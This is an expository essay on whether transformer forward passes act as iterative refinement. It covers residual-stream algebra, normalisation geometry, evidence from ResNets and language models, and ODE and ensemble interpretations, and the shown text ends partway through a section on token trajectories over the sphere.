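# The transformer forward pass as a trajectory: how well iterative refinement describes what the layers do

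## How a transformer carries each token through its layers

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of symbols through a stack of similar layers to produce a prediction. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 for translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. These models take in a text and assign a probability to every token, or word piece, that might come next. The network represents each token in the text as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. Recording one token's vector after every layer gives a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers often call this path a trajectory, in which each step is a layer rather than a word.

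According to a popular account of this path, called iterative refinement or iterative inference, the network forms a rough estimate early and successive layers make small corrections to it. A textbook chapter on the inner workings of language models (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, in *Agentic Large Language Models*) puts the additive formula for a layer under a heading that includes the words "Iterative Refinement", and later calls the whole network an iterative refiner. But the formula follows from how engineers wire the network, so no experiment on a trained model could refute it, while the account is mostly a claim about what training happens to produce. Going through the wiring helps to separate the two.

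### From text to vectors and back

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of short words and fragments of longer ones. The embedding, a table learned in training, then supplies a vector of $d$ numbers for each token. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) compares seven models, including GPT-2 XL, which has $d = 1600$ and 48 layers, and Llama-3-8B, which has $d = 4096$ and 32 layers.

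After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the token's final vector into a score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The matrix holds $d$ numbers for each entry, and the entry's logit is the dot product of those numbers with the final vector, rescaled as described below. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding connects directly to the unembedding. Its predictions depend only on the current token, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows each other one. After "Barack", for example, it can give "Obama" a higher probability. A full-sized transformer has the same direct path alongside its layers. The trajectory therefore starts at a vector that represents the current token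 and ends at one used to score possible next tokens, and even the starting vector can contain a crude prediction.

### What one layer adds

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads. Each head compares a "query" vector from the current position with "key" vectors from that position and all earlier ones, which gives a weight for each position. Later positions are excluded because the model has to predict them. The head then uses the weights to average the positions' "value" vectors and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that which positions a head attends to is separable from what it copies from them, and that the heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together.

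The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector, typically to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back to $d$ numbers.

Most current models also rescale the vector before each block, an arrangement with the name pre-normalisation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the layer as two additions:

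$$\hat h_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \mathrm{FeedForward}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

Here $h_l$ is the token vector that enters layer $l$. Each block works from a normalised copy, and its output goes on top of the original, which nobody has normalised. That running sum is the residual stream, and there is one for each position. If $F_l$ stands for the two outputs together, the layer becomes

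$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

This shorthand omits the token vectors at all earlier positions, which the attention half of $F_l$ also takes as input. A token's path therefore cannot be computed from its starting point alone. In most current models, two occurrences of the word "bank" start from the same vector, and their paths diverge only through attention to their different contexts.

Applying the formula layer after layer, from the embedding $h_0$ to the last of $L$ layers, gives

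$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(h_l).$$

The final vector is the embedding plus everything the blocks added. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. They saw hints that some neurons and heads do this.

The terms in this sum are not independent contributions, because each $F_l$ takes as its input the total of everything before it. More importantly, the equation on its own excludes almost nothing. Any sequence of vectors satisfies it if $F_l$ is defined as the difference between one vector and the next. Even a layer that replaced its input with something unrelated would fit, with $F_l(h) = -h + g(h)$ for some unrelated function $g$. An additive layer can make a small correction, but the equation does not require it to.

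### Architectures where the plain sum fails

The original 2017 transformer normalised the running total after adding each block's output to it (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). This design, called post-normalisation, rescales the whole total at each step, including what earlier layers contributed, so the final vector is no longer a plain sum of outputs.

Two recent designs depart from the plain sum in other ways. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarises a complaint that every output enters the standard stream with the same weight while the total keeps growing, so each layer's share shrinks. The team behind the Kimi models calls this dilution, and its remedy, Attention Residuals, lets each block form its own weighted mixture of earlier outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the rule for the weights, which is a softmax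 over one score per earlier output. Different blocks can then start from different mixtures, so they no longer all share one running sum. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is built on this scheme.

The other design keeps several residual streams per token. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's engineers stack the streams as the rows of a matrix $X_l$ and update them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l).$$

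In DeepSeek-V4, $A_l$ blends the streams into one input for the block, $C_l$ distributes the block's output over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. The engineers constrain $B_l$ to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to one, which keeps the signal from growing uncontrollably over many layers. Because the columns sum to one, the mixing leaves the total over all streams unchanged. Each block therefore still adds its update to that total, with a variable weight, although single streams do not change by addition alone.

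### What lies on the sphere, and what does not

Normalisation is where the sphere in the popular picture comes from. The older of the two common kinds is LayerNorm, which *The Transformer Cookbook* defines as

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the $d$ entries of $x$, the symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and a learned bias, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

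Leave out $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ for a moment. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, proved that what remains is two geometric operations. Subtracting the mean makes the entries sum to zero, which is the same as making the vector perpendicular to the all-ones vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. This is a projection. The projected vector has length

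$$\|x - \mu\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2} = \sqrt{d}\,\sigma,$$

so dividing by $\sigma$ leaves a length of exactly $\sqrt d$, whatever the length was before. With $d = 4$, the vector $(5, 1, 5, 1)$ has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and it becomes $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, of length 2. The vector $(50, 10, 50, 10)$ ends up at the same point, and so does $(105, 101, 105, 101)$.

RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, omits the projection and only divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. This again gives length $\sqrt d$. Our $(5, 1, 5, 1)$ becomes roughly $(1.39, 0.28, 1.39, 0.28)$. The omission seems to matter little in practice. Gupta and colleagues found that in all seven models, including those with RMSNorm, the token vectors have on average almost no component along the all-ones direction anyway.

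After either operation, every vector lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, which is 64 for a model with $d = 4096$. LayerNorm also confines the vectors to the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones vector. In a pre-normalisation model, these vectors are copies read by a block or the unembedding, while the residual stream itself stays unnormalised and isn't confined to a sphere. When Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through the models they tested, the length of the stream grew with depth, to an extreme degree in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, while the normalised copies stayed near $\sqrt d$. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) describes words as particles that travel over a hypersphere, and the path it describes is that of the normalised copies rather than the stream itself.

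The learned parameters mean that even the normalised vector is not quite on a sphere. As Molina explains, the scale $\gamma$ stretches each axis by its own factor, which turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the bias $\beta$ then shifts the ellipsoid away from the origin. Each normalisation step has its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and so its own ellipsoid. However, the stretch and the shift can be treated as part of the matrix that comes next, as Elhage and colleagues do. The sphere is then a fair description of the rescaled vector, though still a poor one of the vector that the layers add to.

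Normalization removes the stream's length from each block's input, but not from the stream itself. The longer the stream, the less an update of a given size can change its direction.

### A token vector has two jobs

The unembedding reads only the final-layer vector at each position, but attention from later positions can read the vectors from earlier layers. A token's vectors therefore have to both predict the next token and supply information to later positions, and these two jobs can require different information. In the text "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", predicting "Tower" at "Eiffel" is easy. But the vectors at "Eiffel" or "Tower" may also have to contain something about Paris so that attention can retrieve it at "of", even though it doesn't help predict "Tower". Elhage and colleagues give this as one reason for not calling these vectors embeddings, since in their view the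 stream "often dedicates subspaces to tokens other than the present token".

The architecture restricts when the second job can take place. Attention reads the vectors that enter its layer, so what one layer adds at some position becomes available to later positions only in the next layer. The last layer's update can therefore affect only the prediction at its own position.

Csordás and colleagues tested how the jobs divide over the other layers of Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. They picked a position in the text, skipped one layer at all positions up to that point, and measured how much the later layers' updates changed at the positions after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network hardly changed these updates, except for a few special layers at the very top. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the others for the prediction at the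 current position. Ten maths problems are a narrow base, although the team reports its main results for other Llama and Qwen models as well. If the finding holds generally, the first half of the network computes most of what later positions use, and the second half mostly serves the prediction at the current position.

A token's vector could change a great deal over twenty layers while the predicted word stays the same, with all of the changes supplying information for later positions. Its trajectory therefore need not be a series of refinements to one answer.

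### Four claims in one picture

"Each layer refines the prediction a little" packs together at least four claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

*Additivity* is the claim that each layer adds its output to a running sum. This is true by construction in a pre-normalisation transformer, so it could fail only in a different architecture, such as one with post-normalisation or Attention Residuals.

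The claim that layers take small steps in a stable coordinate system is empirical and has two parts. To measure step size, Csordás and colleagues divide the length of a layer's update by the length of the stream it is added to. They also compute the cosine between the two, which is positive if the update strengthens what is already there, near zero if it points in a new direction, and negative if it erases some of it. Updates as long as the stream, or updates that mostly cancel it, would count against small steps. However, a small ratio is weak evidence that training has produced a model that refines iteratively, because later steps are relatively small even before the model has learned anything. At the start of training, the blocks all produce outputs of about the same expected length, because normalisation fixes the scale of their inputs, and the stream grows as these outputs accumulate.

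The other half concerns whether directions keep their meaning across layers. All layers add into the same $d$-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues observe that, leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate that whole space, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing any output. One could not rotate it for a single layer and keep the plain addition. The layers therefore share a coordinate system, but a given direction may not stand for the same thing at layer 5 and at layer 50. If a decoder fitted to the vectors at one depth failed on those at another, that would count against stability even if every step were short.

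*Improving prediction* means that the guess decoded from each layer is closer to the model's final output than the guess from the layer before. Testing this requires a decoding method, such as the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate vector, and a measure of distance between probability distributions, usually the KL divergence. The distance is zero at the last layer by definition, so the test is whether it falls steadily across the layers before that. Long stretches without progress, or layers that move the guess away from the final output, would count against the claim. Because the distance is measured from the model's own final output, it can fall steadily even when that output is wrong.

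*Interchangeable layers* is the claim that neighbouring layers do the same kind of work, so that their order matters little. Suppose two neighbours add $F$ and $G$. In the normal order the result is

$$h + F(h) + G(h + F(h)),$$

and after a swap it is

$$h + G(h) + F(h + G(h)).$$

The two orders agree if each layer's output hardly depends on whether the other has already acted. They disagree if $G$ depends on something that $F$ has computed, and a large change in the output after a swap would count against the claim. Short steps don't guarantee agreement, since a block can be very sensitive to a small change in its input. Agreement also doesn't show that the layers do similar work. Elhage and colleagues note that attention heads can write to completely separate parts of the stream and never interact. Swapping two layers that did quite different things in this way would change the output as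 little as swapping two that made successive corrections to one estimate.

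## Why residual connections favour small corrections: the theory

The idea that layers refine an existing estimate comes from image classification. In 2015, residual networks (ResNets) made it practical to train image classifiers with more than a hundred layers. A ResNet is a stack of residual blocks, each of which adds the output of a few convolutional layers to its input: $h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$. A transformer layer's formula has the same form, but its $F_l$ includes attention.

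Deleting almost any single block from a trained ResNet barely hurt its accuracy, and many reorderings of the blocks raised the error only slightly. These findings fitted badly with how most researchers at the time understood depth, with the first layers detecting edges, later layers shapes, and the last layers whole objects. If every block built new features out of the features just below it, deleting or reordering blocks should have ruined the input to all the later ones.

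### One estimate per stage

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that each level of abstraction corresponds to a group of blocks rather than a single block. In a typical ResNet, several blocks in a row work on vectors of the same size, and then a projection changes the size. They call each such group a stage. On their account, the first block of a stage roughly estimates a set of features, the remaining blocks improve the estimate, and the level of abstraction changes only between stages. Deleting a block then lowers the quality of the next block's input without changing what that input represents.

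They put this into a formula. Let $a_i^k$ be the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ the value towards which the feature converges. The estimates are unbiased if, averaged over all inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0.$$

Subtracting this equation for one block from the equation for the next shows that each block's update must average zero over the data. Greff and colleagues tested the equation on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 images. In the first three of the network's four stages, the average error stayed close to zero and the spread of the errors narrowed from block to block. In the last stage, which has only three blocks, the estimates were too low.

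The narrowing spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because the true $A_i$ is unknown and the natural substitute is the output of the stage's last block. If the blocks merely added random, unrelated updates, the error after any block would be the sum of the updates still to come, and its spread would shrink as fewer of them remained, so a random walk would also pass this part of the test. The zero average doesn't rule out much either, since large updates can cancel when averaged over thousands of images, and ResNets use batch normalisation, which pushes averages towards zero anyway.

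The paper's pictures are more direct evidence. Greff and colleagues reproduce an earlier visualisation of one filter over three successive blocks, showing the nine image patches that activated it most after each. After the first block, these were three light sources and six specular highlights (bright reflections on shiny surfaces). Later, eight of the nine were highlights. The filter responded to roughly the same subject throughout but became more selective.

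A transformer's vectors keep the same width from the embedding to the last layer, so it has no visible stages. The rule for ResNets doesn't apply directly, because it would make the whole network one stage that refines one set of features, whereas the trajectory starts at a vector for the current token and ends at one used to predict the next. Some stretches of layers may still refine one representation, but we have to find their boundaries by measurement.

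Greff and colleagues also tried residual layers in a language model, with poor results. In this model, which predates transformers, a few layers transform each word's vector before a recurrent network predicts the next word. With four residual layers, its perplexity (a measure of average surprise per word, where lower is better) was 91.3, barely better than the 92.6 without skip connections. Highway layers, which use a learned gate to overwrite some entries of the vector and keep others, lowered it to 79.1. Greff and colleagues suggest that some features had to change drastically depending on others, such as the type of word, and that addition without a gate does this poorly. Results from four layers in front of a recurrent network are weak evidence about transformers, but they suggest that small additive corrections aren't the best approach to every task.

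### A layer's update and the slope of the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a more exact definition of refinement. It starts from the loss, the number that training pushes down. For a language model this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Write $J(h)$ for the loss that results from applying the network's final classifier directly to a vector $h$. In a transformer, the final normalisation and the unembedding are the classifier. The gradient $\nabla J(h)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A first-order Taylor expansion around $h_l$ then gives

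$$J(h_l + F_l(h_l)) \approx J(h_l) + F_l(h_l) \cdot \nabla J(h_l).$$

To this approximation, a layer lowers the loss if the dot product is negative, which means that its update points at least partly downhill. Repeating the expansion for all layers from $l$ to the last gives

$$J(h_L) \approx J(h_l) + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \nabla J(h_j).$$

Training minimises the left-hand side, and updates that point against the gradient make the sum on the right more negative. Each layer then resembles a step of gradient descent on the vector rather than the weights. No layer can compute the gradient when the model is in use, because the gradient depends on the correct answer. The layer can only have learned updates that tend to point against the gradient on inputs like the training data.

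An example with a single-entry vector shows how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the size of the update. Let the loss be $J(h) = \tfrac12 (h-1)^2$, which is smallest at $h = 1$, and start at $h = 0$, where the gradient is $-1$. For an update of 0.3, the formula predicts a change in loss of $0.3 \times (-1) = -0.3$. The loss actually falls from 0.5 to 0.245, a change of $-0.255$. The difference of 0.045 is the second-order term, which here is half the square of the update. For an update of 2.5, the formula predicts a drop of 2.5, but the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.125 because the step overshoots the target and ends further from it than it started.

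So the argument assumes small updates and does not derive them. Jastrzębski and colleagues note that the first-order term is a good guide when the update is small enough, and that otherwise higher-order terms matter too. For large updates, a negative dot product doesn't guarantee that the loss falls, and a layer could lower the loss a great deal by a jump that the gradient at its starting point hardly predicts. The residual connection itself makes small updates an easy default, because a block that outputs zero passes its input on unchanged, and learning to output almost nothing is easier than learning to copy a vector through several nonlinear layers.

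Small updates also don't guarantee that every layer reduces the loss, because the training loss depends only on their sum. In the example, a network whose layers move $h$ in small steps from 0 down to $-0.5$ and then up to 1 ends with zero loss, although its first layers increase the loss. Whether trained networks reduce the loss at every layer is an empirical question.

For transformers, the final normalisation affects what counts as a small update. It discards the stream's length, so $J$ depends only on the vector's direction, and the part of an update that only lengthens the stream does not change the prediction. Later layers usually add to a longer stream and so turn it less. This makes them more likely to satisfy the premise even if training does not shorten their updates.

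### Early and late blocks in image networks

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's update and the gradient in four kinds of ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The average cosine was negative for all blocks, and in the deeper networks it was more negative in later blocks. It was still far from $-1$, at around $-0.1$ for the last block of a 110-layer ResNet.

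The gradient in this measurement sometimes differs from the one in the derivation. The final classifier accepts only vectors of the size used in the last stage, so for blocks in earlier stages the gradient has to come back through all the remaining blocks. A negative cosine there means that a little more of the same update would help the rest of the network, not that the classifier could already make a better prediction from the vector. For the last stage, Jastrzębski and colleagues attached the classifier directly after each block. The cosines remained negative, and accuracy rose very gradually from one block to the next. This is evidence that the blocks improve the prediction, but only in the last stage.

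In the two of the four networks that have no extra convolutions between stages, the first few blocks made updates up to twice as long as the vector itself, and deleting the earliest of these blocks ruined the network's performance. Most later blocks made relatively small changes, and deleting one of them had little effect. The contrast was much weaker in the other two networks, which do have the extra convolutions. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that some part of the network has to build a representation before other blocks can refine it, and that early residual blocks do this when no other part does.

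They also looked at which images the last five blocks affect. They call an image borderline if a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. A good share of these images became correct after the next block. But as they improved, the loss on images that were already correct got worse, and the loss over the whole test set rose after the last block. The late blocks therefore look more like a general push in a direction that is useful on average than a procedure that corrects errors and leaves everything else alone.

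If late blocks all do the same kind of refinement, one block should be able to do the work of several. Jastrzębski and colleagues first tested this by applying the last block of a trained 110-layer ResNet 20 more times. The vectors grew uncontrollably until the team scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only 51 such images on average, so the gain was about five images. The loss on the test set got worse.

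They then trained networks in which all blocks of a stage from the fifth onwards used the same weights. Sharing the weights alone made the vectors explode at the start of training and led to heavy overfitting. Giving each repetition its own normalisation statistics and parameters fixed most of these problems. The shared 110-layer network then had a test error of 6.62% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters had 6.99%, and the unshared 110-layer network, with three times as many, had 6.13%. On the harder CIFAR-100, the shared 110-layer network did slightly worse than the 38-layer one (29.94% against 29.66%), though a shared 182-layer network did slightly better (29.33%). Repeating one block thus recovers at most some of the benefit of depth, because the late blocks are similar but not identical.

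### The same measurement on a language model

The derivation requires only a plain sum of updates, so it also applies to pre-normalisation transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) points out that it is unclear whether the iterative view applies to post-normalisation models.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the cosine measurement in an appendix, using about 16 million tokens of text and Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, and its magnitude never exceeded 0.05.

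A value of 0.05 is large compared with the cosines between random vectors in the same space. The team joined the vectors at all positions of a text into one vector of 8,388,608 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost exactly perpendicular. Among 250 random vectors, only one pair in twenty had a cosine below $-0.0006$, and virtually all the measured cosines were lower than that. But real updates and gradients have a great deal of structure in common, which could produce larger cosines of either sign by accident. The consistency of the sign is better evidence, because accidental effects of shared structure would give no reason to expect updates to point downhill in every layer.

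However, a cosine of $-0.05$ means that the downhill part of the update is only 5% as long as the whole update, and more than 99% of the squared length is perpendicular to the gradient. The downhill part can still lower the loss substantially if the gradient is steep, but "each layer takes a gradient step" is a poor description of such an update. We can't tell from the cosine what the perpendicular part does. Some of it may be intermediate results that lower the loss only after a later layer transforms them, which would be computation rather than refinement of a prediction.

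In a deletion test in the same appendix, replacing any single layer except the first with a pass-through barely raised the loss. This matches the ResNet results, including the special importance of the first layer.

### Layers as time steps

Another tradition compares the layers to moments in time. An ordinary differential equation (ODE), $\mathrm{d}x/\mathrm{d}t = f(x,t)$, gives the velocity of a point at every place and time, and Euler's method computes an approximate path by taking short straight steps:

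$$x(t+\gamma) = x(t) + \gamma f(x(t), t).$$

With $\gamma f$ as the update, this is the residual formula. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) took the comparison literally in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. They replaced the stack of layers with a network that outputs the velocity, and used a numerical solver to compute the path from it.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, extended the reading to transformers by treating the tokens of a text as interacting particles. A transformer layer first applies attention, which moves each particle in response to the others and corresponds to diffusion. The feed-forward block then moves each particle from its new location independently of the others, which physicists call convection. Numerical analysts use the same alternation, called Lie–Trotter splitting,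 to solve equations with two such terms.

In this proof, Lu and colleagues define the velocity as the block's output divided by the step size. Under that definition, any residual network is an Euler scheme for some equation, even if its layers make huge, unrelated jumps. Like additivity, the correspondence is therefore uninformative without a further condition that a network could fail. It still led Lu and colleagues to a useful design. Following a more accurate splitting scheme, they placed half a feed-forward step before attention and half after it, and the resulting Macaron Net outperformed standard transformers with the same number of parameters on all the tasks they tried. However, the better scores don't show that the token vectors in either network follow a smooth curve.

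The condition with content is that the path approaches a smooth curve as the network gets deeper. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, worked out when this happens for a ResNet with $N$ blocks and updates of the form $\tfrac1N f(x_n, \theta_n)$, where $\theta_n$ are the weights of block $n$. The factor $1/N$ means that doubling the number of blocks halves each update. (It doesn't mean that later updates within one network are shorter than earlier ones.) They proved that the distance between the network's vector and the ODE's path is at most

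$$\frac{e^{\lambda}-1}{2\lambda N}\, C_N,$$

where $\lambda$ limits how strongly the velocity reacts to a change in position, and $C_N$ is the greatest rate at which the velocity changes along the path. If neighbouring blocks have nearly the same weights, $C_N$ stays bounded and the distance shrinks as $N$ grows. If they differ by a fixed amount, $C_N$ typically grows in proportion to $N$ and cancels the benefit of extra depth.

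In one of their counterexamples, the weights alternate between $+1$ and $-1$, and each of the $N$ blocks adds its squared weight divided by $N$. A network that starts at 0 therefore ends at 1. An ODE that interpolates linearly between successive weights passes through zero each time, so its average velocity is only $1/3$ and it ends at $1/3$. This gap doesn't shrink as the network gets deeper, even though each step gets smaller. For the ODE to approximate the network, the steps must be small and neighbouring layers must be similar.

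Engineers usually draw each layer's weights independently at random, so ordinary training doesn't start from similar layers. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) proves that independent weights, with updates scaled by $1/\sqrt N$, lead to a stochastic differential equation, in which the path keeps a random jitter however deep the network is. Getting an ODE requires initial weights that vary smoothly over depth and updates scaled by $1/N$.

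Training could in principle make the weights vary smoothly from layer to layer. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (Cohen, Cont and colleagues, 2021) tested this on trained ResNets of different depths and found that the weights scaled in ways "markedly different" from those the ODE literature assumes. Depending on details such as the smoothness of the activation function, the limit could be a different ODE, a stochastic equation or neither. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) likewise calls the usual scaling assumptions "far from obvious" for trained weights.

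The positive results depend on a favourable start. Sander and colleagues proved that neighbouring weights that begin close together stay close throughout training, but only for linear blocks and a small initial loss. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) analyses when trained networks stay near an ODE, and one of its starting points is a network whose blocks all output zero, which matches an ODE in which nothing moves. Sander and colleagues also tried to save memory by reconstructing earlier vectors from later ones with Euler steps in reverse, which works only if the path is close to smooth. This failed for a standard 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet but worked for very deep networks that had first trained with identical weights in every block. In the ODE networks of Chen and colleagues, neighbouring "layers" are automatically similar because the velocity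 is a continuous function of depth.

So ordinary image networks don't reliably meet the conditions, and these experiments don't cover language models. Even a transformer that met them would not necessarily be refining anything. A planet's orbit also solves a differential equation, but the planet isn't getting closer to an answer. The refinement that Jastrzębski and colleagues describe corresponds to the equation $\mathrm{d}h/\mathrm{d}t = -\nabla J(h)$, in which $h$ always moves downhill on $J$. Mathematicians have studied other special cases of the particle reading, and *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) cites proofs that tokens cluster in some of them.

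### An ensemble of shallow paths

The deletion results had another explanation before Greff and colleagues offered theirs. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, expanded the residual formula. For two blocks it gives

$$h_2 = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_0 + F_0(h_0)).$$

With two residual blocks, information can skip both, pass through either one, or pass through both, which makes four paths. Each further block doubles the number, so a network with 54 blocks has $2^{54}$ paths. Veit and colleagues argue that these paths act like an ensemble of networks whose outputs are added together. Deleting a block removes half of the paths and leaves the other half intact. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) presents this interpretation alongside the ODE one, and both start from the same formula.

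The division into paths is partly a counting convention, because the last term above splits into a contribution from $h_0$ and one from $F_0(h_0)$ only if $F_1$ is linear. A real block contains nonlinear functions and normalisation, so its output for $h_0 + F_0(h_0)$ is not the sum of its outputs for each part separately.

Veit and colleagues deleted random blocks from a trained 110-layer ResNet, which has 54 blocks. The error rose smoothly as they deleted more, reaching around 20% with ten gone. It also rose smoothly as they shuffled more blocks. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. They also measured how much of the gradient passes along paths of different lengths during training. More than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient weakens exponentially with the number of blocks it crosses. Almost all of it came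 along paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

To check that the short paths suffice, they trained a network with a random 23 of its 54 blocks active at each step, which centres the path lengths on about 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal training. But dropping random blocks during training is also known to reduce overfitting, and this benefit could have masked some harm from losing the long paths. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) further complicates the short-path account, because its analysis finds that the ensemble is mostly shallow at the start of training and becomes deeper as training goes on.

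*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) compares two networks to support Veit and colleagues. A 14-layer network with ten parallel residual functions in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, while a 110-layer ResNet with the same number of parameters had 6.37%. This shows that the task doesn't require much depth, but it is poor evidence about how the 110-layer network uses its depth.

An ensemble and iterative refinement both predict robustness to deletion and shuffling, so that robustness can't decide between them. The two accounts differ in how the layers depend on each other. If layers refine an estimate, each later update responds to the error that remains. If layer 10 is deleted, later layers should then change their updates to repair part of the damage, whereas independent members of an ensemble would produce the same outputs as before. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger,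 2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, counts such self-repair among the evidence for iterative inference. If later updates change a great deal and the result gets worse, that would suggest the later layers needed something specific that layer 10 had computed. The paper calls the idea of specialised components along distinct pathways the circuit hypothesis, and treats it as compatible with iterative inference, since one network can do both.

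Applying the same block again is another way to tell an ensemble from refinement. A block that corrects errors should change the vector less each time, because less error remains, whereas an ensemble member would add the same output again. When Jastrzębski and colleagues repeated the last block of their ResNet without scaling down its output, the vectors grew out of control, though a converging correction should have shrunk with each repetition.

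## Motion on the sphere: geometry and theorems

Normalisation discards length, so an update affects the blocks and the unembedding only by changing the token vector's direction. The distance the normalised copy moves over the sphere depends on both the update and the length of the stream.

### How far one update turns a vector

Split an update into a component $a$ along the current vector $h$, which is negative if it points backwards, and a component of length $b$ at right angles to $h$. The new vector extends $\|h\| + a$ in the old direction and $b$ across it. As long as the first of these is positive, the direction turns by the angle $\theta$ with

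$$\tan\theta = \frac{b}{\|h\| + a}.$$

An update of length 10 at right angles to a vector of length 100 turns it by 5.7 degrees. The same update turns a vector of length 400 by only 1.4 degrees.

Cancellation makes the turn larger. If $h$ has length 100 and the update has $a = -90$ and $b = 10$, only 10 units of the old direction remain and the vector turns by 45 degrees. An update whose length is a fraction $q$ of the stream's length, with $q$ below 1, can turn the stream by at most $\arcsin q$, which is 5.7 degrees for $q = 0.1$ and 30 degrees for $q = 0.5$. The ratio of lengths that Csordás and colleagues measured therefore sets an upper limit on the turn, and the ratio and the cosine together determine it.

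The size of the steps doesn't determine where the path ends. Suppose 32 layers each add an update of length 10 to a vector of length 100. If all the updates point in the same direction, at right angles to the starting vector, the final vector is 73 degrees away from it. If the updates are at right angles to each other as well as to the starting vector, the final vector is only 30 degrees away. We therefore can't tell from step size alone whether a path of small steps moves steadily towards something or wanders.

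### Words that travel

Molina's *Traveling Words* describes each token as a particle that starts near its own word and ends in the region closest to the next word. Each attention head computes a candidate direction from every token in view and adds these directions up, weighted by attention. The feed-forward block also adds up directions, but they are fixed vectors learned in training, and the input determines only how much each one contributes.

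The model's top prediction is the word with the highest score, which need not be the word whose unembedding vector makes the smallest angle with the final hidden state. The score also depends on the length of that vector. In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Molina found that rare tokens such as "SPONSORED" have some of the longest vectors and common words such as "in" and "for" have some of the shortest. The bias in the final normalisation also adds a fixed amount to each word's score, whatever the input, and this favours common words such as "the" and "and".

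To test the picture, Molina put 100 common nouns through the attention heads of three layers, one noun at a time, and looked up the words nearest to each result. In the first layer, most heads returned the same noun or a variant of it. In a middle layer, the heads' combined output changed the word drastically and without a clear pattern. Updates in the middle layers may depend on combinations of words, as Molina suggests, and a test with single nouns would miss that. Still, the results give no sign of a steady movement from one word towards the next.

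The paper's best-known evidence is a plot of one trajectory. Molina gave GPT-2 the sentence "To kill two birds with one stone" and recorded the vector at "one" after each layer. He applied the final normalisation to each vector and reduced the results to three dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The path starts near the embedding of "one" and gets closer to the embedding of "stone" with each layer.

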